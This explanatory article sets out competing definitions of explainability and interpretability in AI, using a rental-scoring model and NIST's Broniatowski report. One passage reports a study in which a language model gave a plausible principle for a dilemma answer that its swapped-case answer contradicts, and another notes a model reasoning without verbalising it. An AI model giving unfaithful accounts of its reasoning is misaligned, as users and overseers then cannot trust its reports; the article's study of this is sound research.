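# Explainability and interpretability in AI: what the terms mean and how to explain AI systems to different audiences

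## What does it mean to explain or interpret an AI system?

Explainability and interpretability describe how far people can find out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works and what its outputs mean. An explanation of an AI system is information about how or why it produced an output, or about how it works in general. It can be a formula, a chart, the list of reasons in a refusal letter, or a paragraph that a chatbot writes about its own answer. The research field that develops explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

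AI systems influence decisions about loans, housing, jobs and medical treatment, and the people who build them, rely on them or live with their results often cannot see what produced a given output. These people want explanations for different reasons. A developer may be looking for a bug, while someone who has lost a flat may suspect an error in her records. Many researchers treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, and those who separate the words disagree about the difference. The underlying ideas are simpler than this dispute, and a small example can show most of them.

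### A model small enough to read

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output, which may be a number, a category such as "spam", or, for a language model, text. A developer chooses the general form of the function. A training procedure then sets the numbers in it so that its outputs fit a collection of past cases, called the training data.

Take a model that estimates whether a rental applicant will turn out to be a good tenant. The setting follows an example from Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the numbers are fictional. The model combines three facts about the applicant into a score, z:

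z = −1 + 0.6 × (years of rental history) + 0.8 × (income-to-rent ratio) − 0.9 × (late payments)

The multipliers 0.6, 0.8 and −0.9 are the model's weights. Since z can be any number, a second step squeezes it into a probability of success between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores bring it closer to 1. Statisticians call a model of this form a logistic regression. The system accepts an applicant if the probability is at least 0.70, which requires a score of about 0.85 or higher.

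Suppose an applicant has never rented before, has an income of 2.5 times the rent, and has one late payment on record, for a phone bill. Her score is −1 + 0 + 2.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.52, so the system rejects her. This is the whole computation, and anyone with a calculator can repeat it.

### Why a large neural network is different

A neural network also multiplies and adds, but in layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and passes the results to the next layer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that today's large language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Their size is only part of what makes them hard to explain. In the rental model, the weight 0.6 applies to years of rental history, but a weight deep inside a network applies to the result of earlier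 calculations, and usually nobody can say what that result represents.

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, worked from rules supplied by human experts. Under one rule, roughly stated, if an organism is Gram-negative (as shown by a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that it is *Neisseria*. A doctor can read that rule, disagree with it and propose a better one. A neural network's weights contain no rules that a doctor could read this way, and neither do its activations, the intermediate results it computes while processing a particular input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as lists of raw numbers, opaque to a human reader, and presents a tool that translates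 them into text.

A neural network is hard to explain even for its developer, who has every number in it. Outsiders face a further obstacle because companies keep some models secret. In the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes research on the internals of its Claude models, its researchers write of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

### One question, several correct answers

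Even when a model is as simple as the rental one, "why was I rejected?" does not have a single answer. All of these are true:

- The applicant's probability came out at 0.52, and the cut-off is 0.70.
- She has no rental history.
- She has a late payment on record, and without it she would have passed.
- Someone chose to put the cut-off at 0.70. At 0.50 the system would have accepted her.
- The training procedure found that, among past tenants, longer rental histories went with success.

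A developer checking the code wants the arithmetic, with the weights. A letting agent, who handles the flat for the landlord, has to decide whether to go along with the rejection, and so needs to know what 0.52 means and whether the file contains anything the model could not take into account. A regulator treats one applicant mostly as a sample, and wants to know where the weights came from and whether the system treats whole groups of people unfairly. The applicant wants to know whether the facts are right and what she can do next. The coefficients would be an accurate answer but of little use to her. In Broniatowski's version of the case, the useful answer, which is also accurate, is that she should build up a rental history, and she can understand that without knowing any machine learning.

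This also happens outside rental scoring. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the MYCIN project, describes how the program's builders reviewed its poor answers. They found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew, what was known about the patient and what the conversation had covered. So an explanation always has an audience, which means the people it is for, their role, knowledge and purpose, and the decision they face.

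### Kinds of explanation

The rental model needs no separate explanation of its mechanism, because the formula is the mechanism. Machine-learning researchers call a model interpretable when it is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its working directly, as with this formula or a short decision tree. For a model that people cannot follow, often called a black box, they use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method usually produces afterwards. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) surveys the field, from interpretable models to post-hoc methods. A well-known post-hoc method, LIME, varies a single input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small readable model to the results. Broniatowski reproduces a case in which an image classifier had labelled a husky as a wolf. LIME's output highlighted the snow in the background, from which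 a developer can infer a good deal about what the classifier had learned. But the small model only approximates the large one and can misrepresent it, a risk that does not arise when the reader has the actual formula.

LIME's explanation of the husky is local because it covers one output. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. For the rental model, "you had no rental history" is a local explanation, and "each extra year of rental history adds 0.6 to the score" is a global one. Someone can collect many local explanations without learning how the system behaves in general. In their literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that local and global explanations carry different information, and that a global explanation may help a user make sense of the local ones.

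Explaining an output is also different from explaining the process that produced it. An output of 0.52 means that the model rates this applicant's chances as little better than even, well below what the landlord requires. This explains the output without mentioning the model's weights. An explanation of the process would cover the weighted sum and the squeezing step, and could also cover the training data and the choice of cut-off. Someone could understand the whole process and still not know how to interpret the number.

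Finally, an explanation can be convincing without being true. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the standard terms "plausibility", for how convincing an explanation appears or how well it matches human reasoning, and "faithfulness", for how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision. If the letting agent told the applicant that her references were weak, she might well believe it, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the model has no input for references.

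Language models provide less obvious examples. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model answered that the car should go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model answered that the car should swerve into the men. The principle is respectable, and a reader who saw only the first answer would have no reason to doubt the explanation. But the principle cannot have decided the answer, because following it would mean going straight on in both cases.

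### A short history

AI systems were easier to explain when people wrote their rules. MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English translation would help doctors too, and later replaced the command with two others, WHY and HOW. When the program requested a fact, such as whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see which rule needed the answer and what the program was trying to establish. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, says that an explanation could "simply entail printing each rule", so long as the rules adequately showed why the program had acted. The rules often failed to show this. Mueller and colleagues cite a rule that an infection in someone who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may be fungal.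 MYCIN could print that rule, but its knowledge base didn't include the reason living there mattered. This was harmless for doctors who already knew the reason, but a serious gap for students, and researchers spent much of the 1980s on systems that could justify their rules and adapt to the person asking.

Expert systems such as MYCIN then lost favour, and Mueller and colleagues describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, revived interest in explanation because users could not defend the decisions of such systems and developers often did not understand them either. In May 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a four-year explainable AI programme. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists questions a user should be able to answer, including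 "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?". Eleven teams worked on systems and a twelfth on the psychology of explanation. DARPA considered three strategies: change deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, train models with a more readable structure, or experiment on a black box and infer a simpler model of it. Gunning and Aha also saw a trade-off in which the most accurate methods are the hardest to explain, though their graph of it is a sketch, not a plot of measurements. They were firmer that explanations must be judged by whether they help people, which requires experiments with human users.

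Language models brought another change, because a user can ask one why it gave an answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the reply is a report of anything, since the model generates it by the same process as the answer and has no access to a record of that process. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic. Across 18 models, self-explanations reduced other models' errors in predicting the explainer's behaviour by 11 to 37 per cent, more than explanations from outside models did. Yet between 5 and 15 per cent of the self-explanations misled every predictor. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out a trained network's computations from its internal activity. For years Anthropic's team aimed at a full account of those computations, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved towards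 work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that what models write about their reasoning may become a poorer guide to it, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

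## What do researchers and standards bodies mean by the two words?

*Clarifying Model Transparency* (2025) and *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, both note that neither "explainability" nor "interpretability" has an agreed definition. Some people treat interpretability as a property of the model, while others think it depends on the person trying to understand it. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a system is interpretable and both be right by their own definitions.

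### Two words for one thing

The simplest position is that the words are synonyms. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2017) wrote, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'." He defined both as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a definition he took from Biran and Cotton. He also distinguished explanation from justification. An explanation is one way to reach that understanding; another is to make a system's decisions easy to understand in the first place. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but need not describe how the system reached it. For example, a landlord who defends a rejection by pointing out that first-time renters often fall behind has justified the decision, regardless of how the model reached it.

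In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". Many later papers borrow this definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim based it on a dictionary entry for "interpret" and left explanation undefined. The definition doesn't restrict where the understandable terms come from, so a readable formula meets it, and so does a black box with a good separate explainer. The wording also fits explainability, and *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) cites Doshi-Velez and Kim for its definition of that term.

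### Readable models and explained ones

Other researchers use the two words to contrast two ways of building a system. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reserves "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly. In "explainable" machine learning, "a second (posthoc) model is created to explain the first black box model". Rudin thinks an all-purpose definition of interpretability is impossible because what counts varies with the domain, but an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form". For example, a developer might cap the number of inputs or force the rental score to rise with income. Rudin uses the distinction to argue against explained black boxes in high-stakes decisions, and objects to calling the second model's output an "explanation" because "summary of predictions" would mislead people less.

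*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 contributions to the field, describes interpretability as a "passive characteristic of a model", the level at which it makes sense to a human observer. It describes explainability as active, meaning "any action or procedure taken by a model" to clarify its internal functions. This distinction sorts most cases the same way Rudin's does, but one system can have both properties. The rental formula is interpretable as it stands, and if the software also printed each applicant's largest penalty, it would be explainable too.

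The scheme has a flaw, because a list of terms on the next page defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", and an ability to explain hardly sounds passive. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* repeats both statements. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability more convincingly because they include the audience. They define it as the details and reasons that a model gives a certain audience "to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

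Some sources reverse the distinction. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat explainability as the broader idea, whereas *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* treats interpretability as broader and as the goal that explanations serve. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper that draws on work with the Canadian AI industry, uses interpretability for the question "How does the model function internally?" and explainability for why the model made a particular decision. In *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, explainability answers "how?", as it does for NIST.

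A few papers associate explainability with the person who explains and interpretability with the person who listens. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, defines explainability as providing insights to a particular audience to fulfil a need, and interpretability as how far those insights make sense given what that audience knows. *GFGE* (2026) similarly defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account, and interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive "a meaningful understanding" from one. On this view, a correct chart can be explainable but not interpretable to a tenant who cannot read it. *GFGE* presents the two as different roles, "not disjoint labels to AI systems", so it is odd to ask whether a given model is interpretable or explainable.

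### Taking a network apart

"Interpretability" is also the name of a research field. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a trained network. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that track something recognisable in the input. When they find one, they collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and give it a label. They can test the label further by altering the pattern and checking whether the output changes as the label would lead them to expect.

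This sense reverses the usual application of the word, because the field studies large neural networks, which are Rudin's standard example of models without interpretability. Many practitioners lean towards the second usage. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 15 interviews with people in industry and academia. In 10 of them, the interviewee took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. These 10 saw explainability as the broader and less technical term.

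### Lipton's case against a single meaning

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that it is a mistake to search for one correct definition of interpretability. He observed that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant. This could mean either that everyone agreed on a definition but no one had written it down, or that the term was ill-defined and the claims had "a quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature pointed to the second explanation.

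Lipton looked first at why people ask for interpretability. They all care about something that a model's score on test data leaves out, but their goals differ. Some want to trust the model. Others want to learn about causes in the world, to know whether the model will still work when conditions change, to get more information than a bare prediction, or to check that decisions are fair. These goals need different solutions. Lipton points out that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. But accuracy gives little assurance that a model used in sentencing treats racial groups fairly.

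He then sorted the properties that people call interpretability into two groups. One group, which he called transparency, concerns how the model works and has three levels.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The rental formula easily meets this definition. For a decision tree, simulatability can mean either taking in the whole tree at once or following one case through it. A balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints is far too big to take in at once, but following any one applicant through it takes ten questions.

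*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation on its own. A formula is not decomposable if its inputs are anonymous codes or elaborate combinations of other measurements. Lipton warns that even intuitive weights can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are the most likely to get the vaccine.

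*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but when Lipton wrote, they could not prove this for deep networks.

The other group is post-hoc interpretability, which covers useful information people can extract from a model without necessarily learning how it works. Lipton's examples are written explanations, visualisations, accounts of what affects the output for inputs close to a given one, and comparisons with similar cases ("this tumour looks like these others"). People are interpretable only in this way. A doctor can say why she chose a treatment, but nobody can trace the computation in her brain.

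Separating these notions shows that some familiar claims are not true in general. A linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs is algorithmically transparent but neither simulatable nor decomposable, and a small neural network may be easier to follow than a large decision tree. Lipton concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first fix a specific definition and then show that the model meets it. A year later, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he criticised both sceptics and advocates of interpretable machine learning for failing to do so.

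Researchers still use Lipton's taxonomy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees so that they remain simulatable. But the paper also shows how the meanings of his terms can change over time. It describes algorithmic transparency as a property of models whose mathematical process "from input to output" is open to scrutiny, while Lipton applied the term to the procedure that trains them. A neural network with published weights arguably meets the 2026 definition, but it doesn't meet Lipton's.

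### What the standards bodies chose

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define AI terms in a joint standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022). It calls a system explainable if the system can express the "important factors influencing" its results in terms that people can follow. *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI, reproduces this definition. ETSI prefers the word "explicability" because, it says, "explainability" is not commonly accepted in UK English. It describes explicability as being able to "show your working".

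In September 2025, ISO/IEC published a second document, the technical specification TS 6254, which has both words in its title. ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". They acknowledge that "some circles" call this concept interpretability and use explainability differently, but they decline to make the distinction. They chose one umbrella term so that organisations could use the guidance to comply with legal requirements under either name. The list of definitions does not include "interpretability" alone, but it does include "intrinsic interpretability", for a model whose own structure represents its criteria and decision process intelligibly. According to a note, millions of parameters do not usually count as intelligible.

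The change from "express" to "enables" affects whether a short decision tree counts as explainable. On a strict reading of the 2022 definition, it may not, because a tree expresses nothing unless somebody adds a display. The 2025 text covers it, because a note includes methods that enable people to form their own interpretations. ISO/IEC also distinguish an explanation, which comes from expressing the reasons, from an interpretation, which comes from a human understanding them.

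The same document allows a wider range of reasons than Miller does. The reasons can be a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, or a justification, which is sufficient for choosing that decision, without any assumption about what actually affected it. ISO/IEC counts a justification as an explanation once it is put into words that people can understand, whereas Miller holds that a justification need not explain the decision at all.

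The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles guide many governments, describes explainability in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* as letting people affected by an outcome "understand how it was arrived at". The information should be easy to understand and should let anyone the outcome harms challenge it. The document does not use the word "interpretability".

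"Transparency" also has several meanings. For Lipton, it means that people can understand the mechanism. ISO/IEC define it as communicating appropriate information about a system to relevant stakeholders, and the OECD includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. A well-documented neural network can therefore meet the ISO/IEC definition without meeting Lipton's. ETSI points out that in computer science, a transparent process can be one that runs without the user's awareness, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

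### Four objects under seven definitions

The table applies the definitions to four cases from rental scoring, one per column. The first is a decision tree with five rules that accepts or rejects applicants. The second is a feature-attribution chart for one rejection by a black-box model, with a score for how much each input pushed the output up or down. The third is a feature inside a neural network that researchers have labelled "unstable income". The fourth is a letter that tells an applicant in plain language that the system rejected her because she has no rental history. Most of the entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions, since the sources seldom discuss these exact cases.

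| Definition | Five-rule tree | Attribution chart | Labelled feature | Rejection letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller: synonyms | Interpretable and explainable | Explanation, if the reader can learn the cause from it | Helps an expert, if the feature affected the decision | Explanation if it gives the cause, otherwise at most a justification |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: understandable terms | Interpretable | Interpretable to those who can read it | Interpretable to those who understand the label | Interpretable |
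| Rudin: readable model or second model | Interpretable | Explainable, or rather a summary of predictions | The network remains a black box | Depends on whether the model behind it is readable |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: passive or active | Interpretable | Explainability | Explainability, for researchers | Explainability, for applicants |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Nothing to reverse-engineer | Outside the field | Central case | Outside the field |
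| ISO/IEC, TS 6254 | Intrinsically interpretable | Feature-based explanation | Contributes if it reveals a reason for the behaviour | Explanation, even if it only justifies |
| OECD | Explainable once someone puts the rules plainly | Too technical for many applicants | No use to applicants | Explainability, if she can use it to challenge the result |

The definitions mostly agree about the tree. They differ most over the labelled feature, which one group of researchers treats as a prime example of interpretability but which, for Rudin, leaves the network uninterpretable. Suppose the letter attributed the rejection to weak references, but the model had no input for references. The letter would not count as an explanation under ISO/IEC 22989, because references did not influence the result, or under Miller's definition, because they did not cause it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would also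 reject it, because they require an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the decision-maker. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition has no such condition. The letter would apparently count under TS 6254, provided that weak references are a sufficient reason to reject someone.

### Do we need the concept at all?

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability*, which Pedeferri (2021) summarised in an article of the same name, goes further than Lipton. Krishnan, a philosopher, argues that "interpretability" and related terms lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are of little help with the problems that led people to demand interpretability. She also doubts that there is a general black-box problem. People want decisions that are accurate and free of discrimination, and interpretability is at most one means to that. A regulator who suspects a letting system of bias can compare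 its decisions across groups without examining how the model works.

"Interpretability" is a vague term, but the narrower notions it covers can be precise. For example, an experiment can test whether people can simulate a given model in ten minutes. Rudin also denies that a single definition is possible, but for many problems with tabular data she can judge a model's interpretability by how few elements it contains.

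Doshi-Velez and Kim partly agree with Krishnan about whether anyone needs interpretability. In their view, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance work without explanations because mistakes have no serious consequences or because engineers have thoroughly studied and validated the system. They think the need arises from incompleteness, when nobody can write down everything the system ought to do. Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot do that for a kind of unfairness they haven't thought of.

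Lipton retells a case from work by Caruana and colleagues that shows why this matters. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because those records contain the same pattern. Someone who reads the model and knows medicine can spot the problem without having suspected asthma in advance.

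This seems a good reply to the claim that direct testing can replace interpretability everywhere, but much of Krishnan's argument still holds. When a regulator can name the harm it fears, measuring that harm usually provides better evidence than an explanation does. Grote takes an intermediate position on medical AI in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works outside its original setting or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

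Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) object in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable, because four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science apply to them as they do to other phenomena. On one traditional account, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the particular circumstances. The network's weights and the applicant's file together entail the output, so a derivation exists, however long it is. People still lack an explanation they can understand. For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation is something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. Going from the full arithmetic to "you have no rental history" would be an example.

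This clears up a confusion, since people who say "nobody can explain it" often mean "nobody can follow the explanation". But it makes explainability nearly useless as a requirement, because every network would be explainable and a company could comply by printing the weights. The kind of explanation also matters. Miller reports that most researchers no longer accept the derivation account as a theory of everyday explanation, in which people pick one or two causes and want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that their notion of interpretation covers this selection. In that case, most of the practical difficulty lies in interpretation, and calling the network explainable settles little. Rudin's worry also applies to interpretation, since a simplified version may no longer describe what the original model does.

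### What the choice of definition changes

One of the practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* wanted a definition because products that affect people's lives depend on "making sure we are making it the right way". Suppose a housing authority orders a scoring system under a contract that says the model "must be interpretable". Under Rudin's definition, the supplier has to deliver something like the five-rule tree, but under Doshi-Velez and Kim's, it can deliver a black box with readable letters. An inspector could check different things in the two products, and the contract doesn't specify which one the authority has bought.

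The definition also affects what counts as evidence. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) treats explainability as the ability to give an after-the-fact reason for a specific output. Each module of its system for rating website credibility produces a justification, but the paper states that it did not evaluate the quality of those justifications. By that definition, a system can count as explainable even if nobody has checked whether its reasons are good. If interpretability is relative to an audience, as Zhou and Danks argue in work cited by *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025), then a developer has to specify whether that audience is engineers, users or affected people and measure success against their goals.

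Whether requiring explainability reduces accuracy depends on the definition. The OECD warns that it may, because it may mean reducing a problem to a set of variables small enough for humans to understand. That concern applies if the model itself has to be readable, though Rudin disputes that such models are usually less accurate. It does not apply to a post-hoc explanation, which leaves the model unchanged but may be wrong.

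## How does NIST separate explainability from interpretability?

NIST defines explainability and interpretability as separate properties in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It published the framework in January 2023 and is now revising it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the section with these definitions, describes explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output" in the context of what the designers built the system to do.

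NIST links transparency, explainability and interpretability to different questions. Transparency, the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs, concerns "what happened". Explainability concerns "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it did and what the decision means for the user. For the rejected rental applicant, what happened is that a scoring system processed her file, gave her 0.52 and turned her down. The "how" is the weighted sum, the squeezing step and the cut-off of 0.70. The "why" is that she has no record as a tenant, so renting to her would be a risk for the landlord.

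The definitions closely follow Broniatowski's 2021 report, NISTIR 8367, which is also the source of the rental example. Broniatowski looked for the difference between the two terms in the user's mind, while most computer scientists had looked for it in the model. He argues that interpreting and explaining are separate mental processes.

### Exact detail and gist

Broniatowski relies on fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed to explain how people remember and use information. According to the theory, someone who reads that an applicant's probability of success is 0.52 forms several mental representations of it at once. The most exact, the verbatim representation, is the number itself. The others are gists, simple readings of what the number means, such as "a coin toss" or "risky". The reader forms the gists in parallel with the verbatim representation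 rather than by simplifying it, and she draws on what she already knows about tenants and probabilities to do so.

Gists differ in precision. The least precise are categories, and the most basic categories are "some" and "none". More precise gists put things in order, such as "more" and "less". People prefer to decide with the least precise representation that still separates their options. Suppose a letting agent is choosing between applicants with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.91. "Risky" and "safe" are enough to tell them apart. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.91, both applicants are safe, so the agent uses the more precise "safer". She needs the exact numbers only for finer questions, such as how much more deposit to ask for. To choose, she also needs a value from long-term memory, in this case that reliable tenants are good to have.

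Fuzzy-trace theory is more favourable to intuition than the better-known work on heuristics and biases, which associates intuitive judgement with error. Its proponents hold that people rely more on gist as they gain experience, and that experts use it more than novices in the same field. Broniatowski reports that the theory also predicts choices more accurately than cumulative prospect theory, the leading account in the heuristics tradition, though the work he cites is Reyna's and his own.

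He maps his two terms onto the theory. An interpretation is a gist that puts an output in context and connects it to the user's goals and values. An explanation is a detailed representation of the mechanism that produced the output. He considers an explanation closer to verbatim detail than an interpretation is, though it is not strictly a verbatim memory. People judge an explanation by whether it matches the implementation, and an interpretation by whether it makes sense given what the system is for.

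His simplest example is a car's check-engine light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The driver can act on that without understanding fuel flow, but the mechanic needs to know what the software detected. To find out, she plugs in a tool that displays a diagnostic code, which means little to anyone without training.

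### Antibiotics and a suspicious classifier

A medical example shows more of what Broniatowski wants from an interpretation. A logistic regression, like the rental model, advises doctors on whether to prescribe antibiotics for nose and throat infections. It puts the chance that a patient's illness is bacterial at 5 to 10 per cent. An explanation would list the model's coefficients and the patient's values for symptoms such as sore throat, fever, swollen tonsils and cough. It would multiply and add them to arrive at 5 to 10 per cent, and end by reporting that this means no further tests and no antibiotics.

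The interpretation brings in values, namely that getting better is good, side effects are bad, and unnecessary prescriptions harm other people by promoting antibiotic resistance. So the system would tell the doctor that the likelihood of antibiotics helping is "virtually nil" and that they could cause uncomfortable side effects and, if used needlessly, harm others. The recommendation is the same, but the doctor now has reasons to weigh.

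She also has somebody else's judgement about what 5 to 10 per cent means. That could still be one patient in ten, and Broniatowski accepts that an expert might prescribe anyway because "it's better to be safe than sorry", which is also a gist that fits the number. Whoever writes the interpretation therefore has a good deal of influence over the decision. The same is true in his weather example, where a forecasting model gives a 6.1342 per cent chance of rain. A beachgoer without technical training takes this as essentially no chance and sets off. Someone who knows both meteorology and data science makes a better-informed decision from the explanation, recognising an approaching cold front in the model's coefficients and making other plans.

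In his most detailed example, a social media platform wants to remove malicious accounts automatically and has four classifiers to choose from. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that a classifier labels correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious accounts that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

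| Measure | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | k-nearest-neighbour | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.267 | 0.732 | 0.524 | 0.907 |
| Precision | 0.563 | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
| Recall | 0.897 | 0.716 | 0.637 | 0.617 |
| F1 | 0.692 | 0.834 | 0.722 | 0.718 |

A novice who goes by the exact numbers picks the support vector machine because it has the highest F1 score and perfect precision. Precision matters most here because a false alarm removes an innocent person's account. The expert rules out k-nearest-neighbour because its accuracy of 0.524 is "essentially no" accuracy if there are two equally common classes. Naive Bayes has even lower accuracy, but it is informative because reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3 per cent of the time. The expert suspects a fault in the support vector machine's implementation, since a precision of exactly 1.000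 is "too good to be true", and chooses logistic regression.

The example supports the point about background knowledge, but it also shows the limits of gist. Broniatowski suggests that a classifier can reach perfect precision by correctly classifying only a few cases, but this one's recall of 0.716 means it caught about seven in ten of the malicious accounts. The expert's suspicion is a good reason to check the test, but it may be wrong. The figures for naive Bayes are also impossible, because any classifier with that precision and recall must be right at least 52 per cent of the time. The text gives naive Bayes and logistic regression equal F1 scores, while the table lists 0.692 and 0.718. The numbers are hypothetical, so these errors don't affect the psychological argument, but only a reader who checks the exact details would catch them.

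### Why one output may not suit everybody

Broniatowski reviews three reasons people differ in how much they rely on detail. Numerate people understand percentages and fractions, and are misled less by how a number is presented. People with a high "need for cognition", a preference for mental effort, answer more consistently when researchers describe the same gamble in different words, presumably because they notice that the problems match. Experts rely more on gist within their field. For example, NASA engineers making decisions about cargo launches sort the options into "costly" and "costless".

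Very little of this evidence is about AI. Most of it comes from studies of gambles, stories, jury awards, medical decisions and space missions. The exceptions include a few preprints and a study by Hoffman and colleagues, in which users with computer science backgrounds were more likely to find a system useful and trustworthy if they understood how it worked. Broniatowski's conclusion that developers should tailor a system's output to different users is therefore mostly an inference from how people handle other information. This inference is reasonable because a model's output is often just a number, and there is no obvious reason for people to read a risk score from a computer differently from a risk in a medical leaflet.

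It is less clear how the developer should use the inference, because one person's traits can suggest different explanations. A senior data scientist at a letting company is numerate, which predicts that they will be willing to use detail, but also an expert, which predicts that they will rely on gist. Broniatowski therefore considers what kind of expertise the person has. A developer who knows nothing about housing can use the mechanism to check that a model meets its accuracy target, but may not see what that target means for tenants. A housing officer with no training in machine learning would probably find the mechanism confusing and want the result in familiar terms. Someone with both kinds of knowledge can work out the meaning from the mechanism. He concludes that no single measure of explainability or interpretability suits everybody, though researchers might define one relative to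 a particular audience's skills and traits.

Broniatowski also thinks human experts show what an interpretable system could look like. Expert tennis players tend to justify their shots by the goals of the game, while novices concentrate on the mechanics of the stroke. An expert can say what she was trying to do even though she cannot describe everything her body did. Broniatowski calls a system that could do the same a "grey-box model". In 2021 he left open whether software could produce such rationales without experts to curate them. Language models now write them fluently, but it is still an open question whether the rationales are true.

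### Two meanings of "why"

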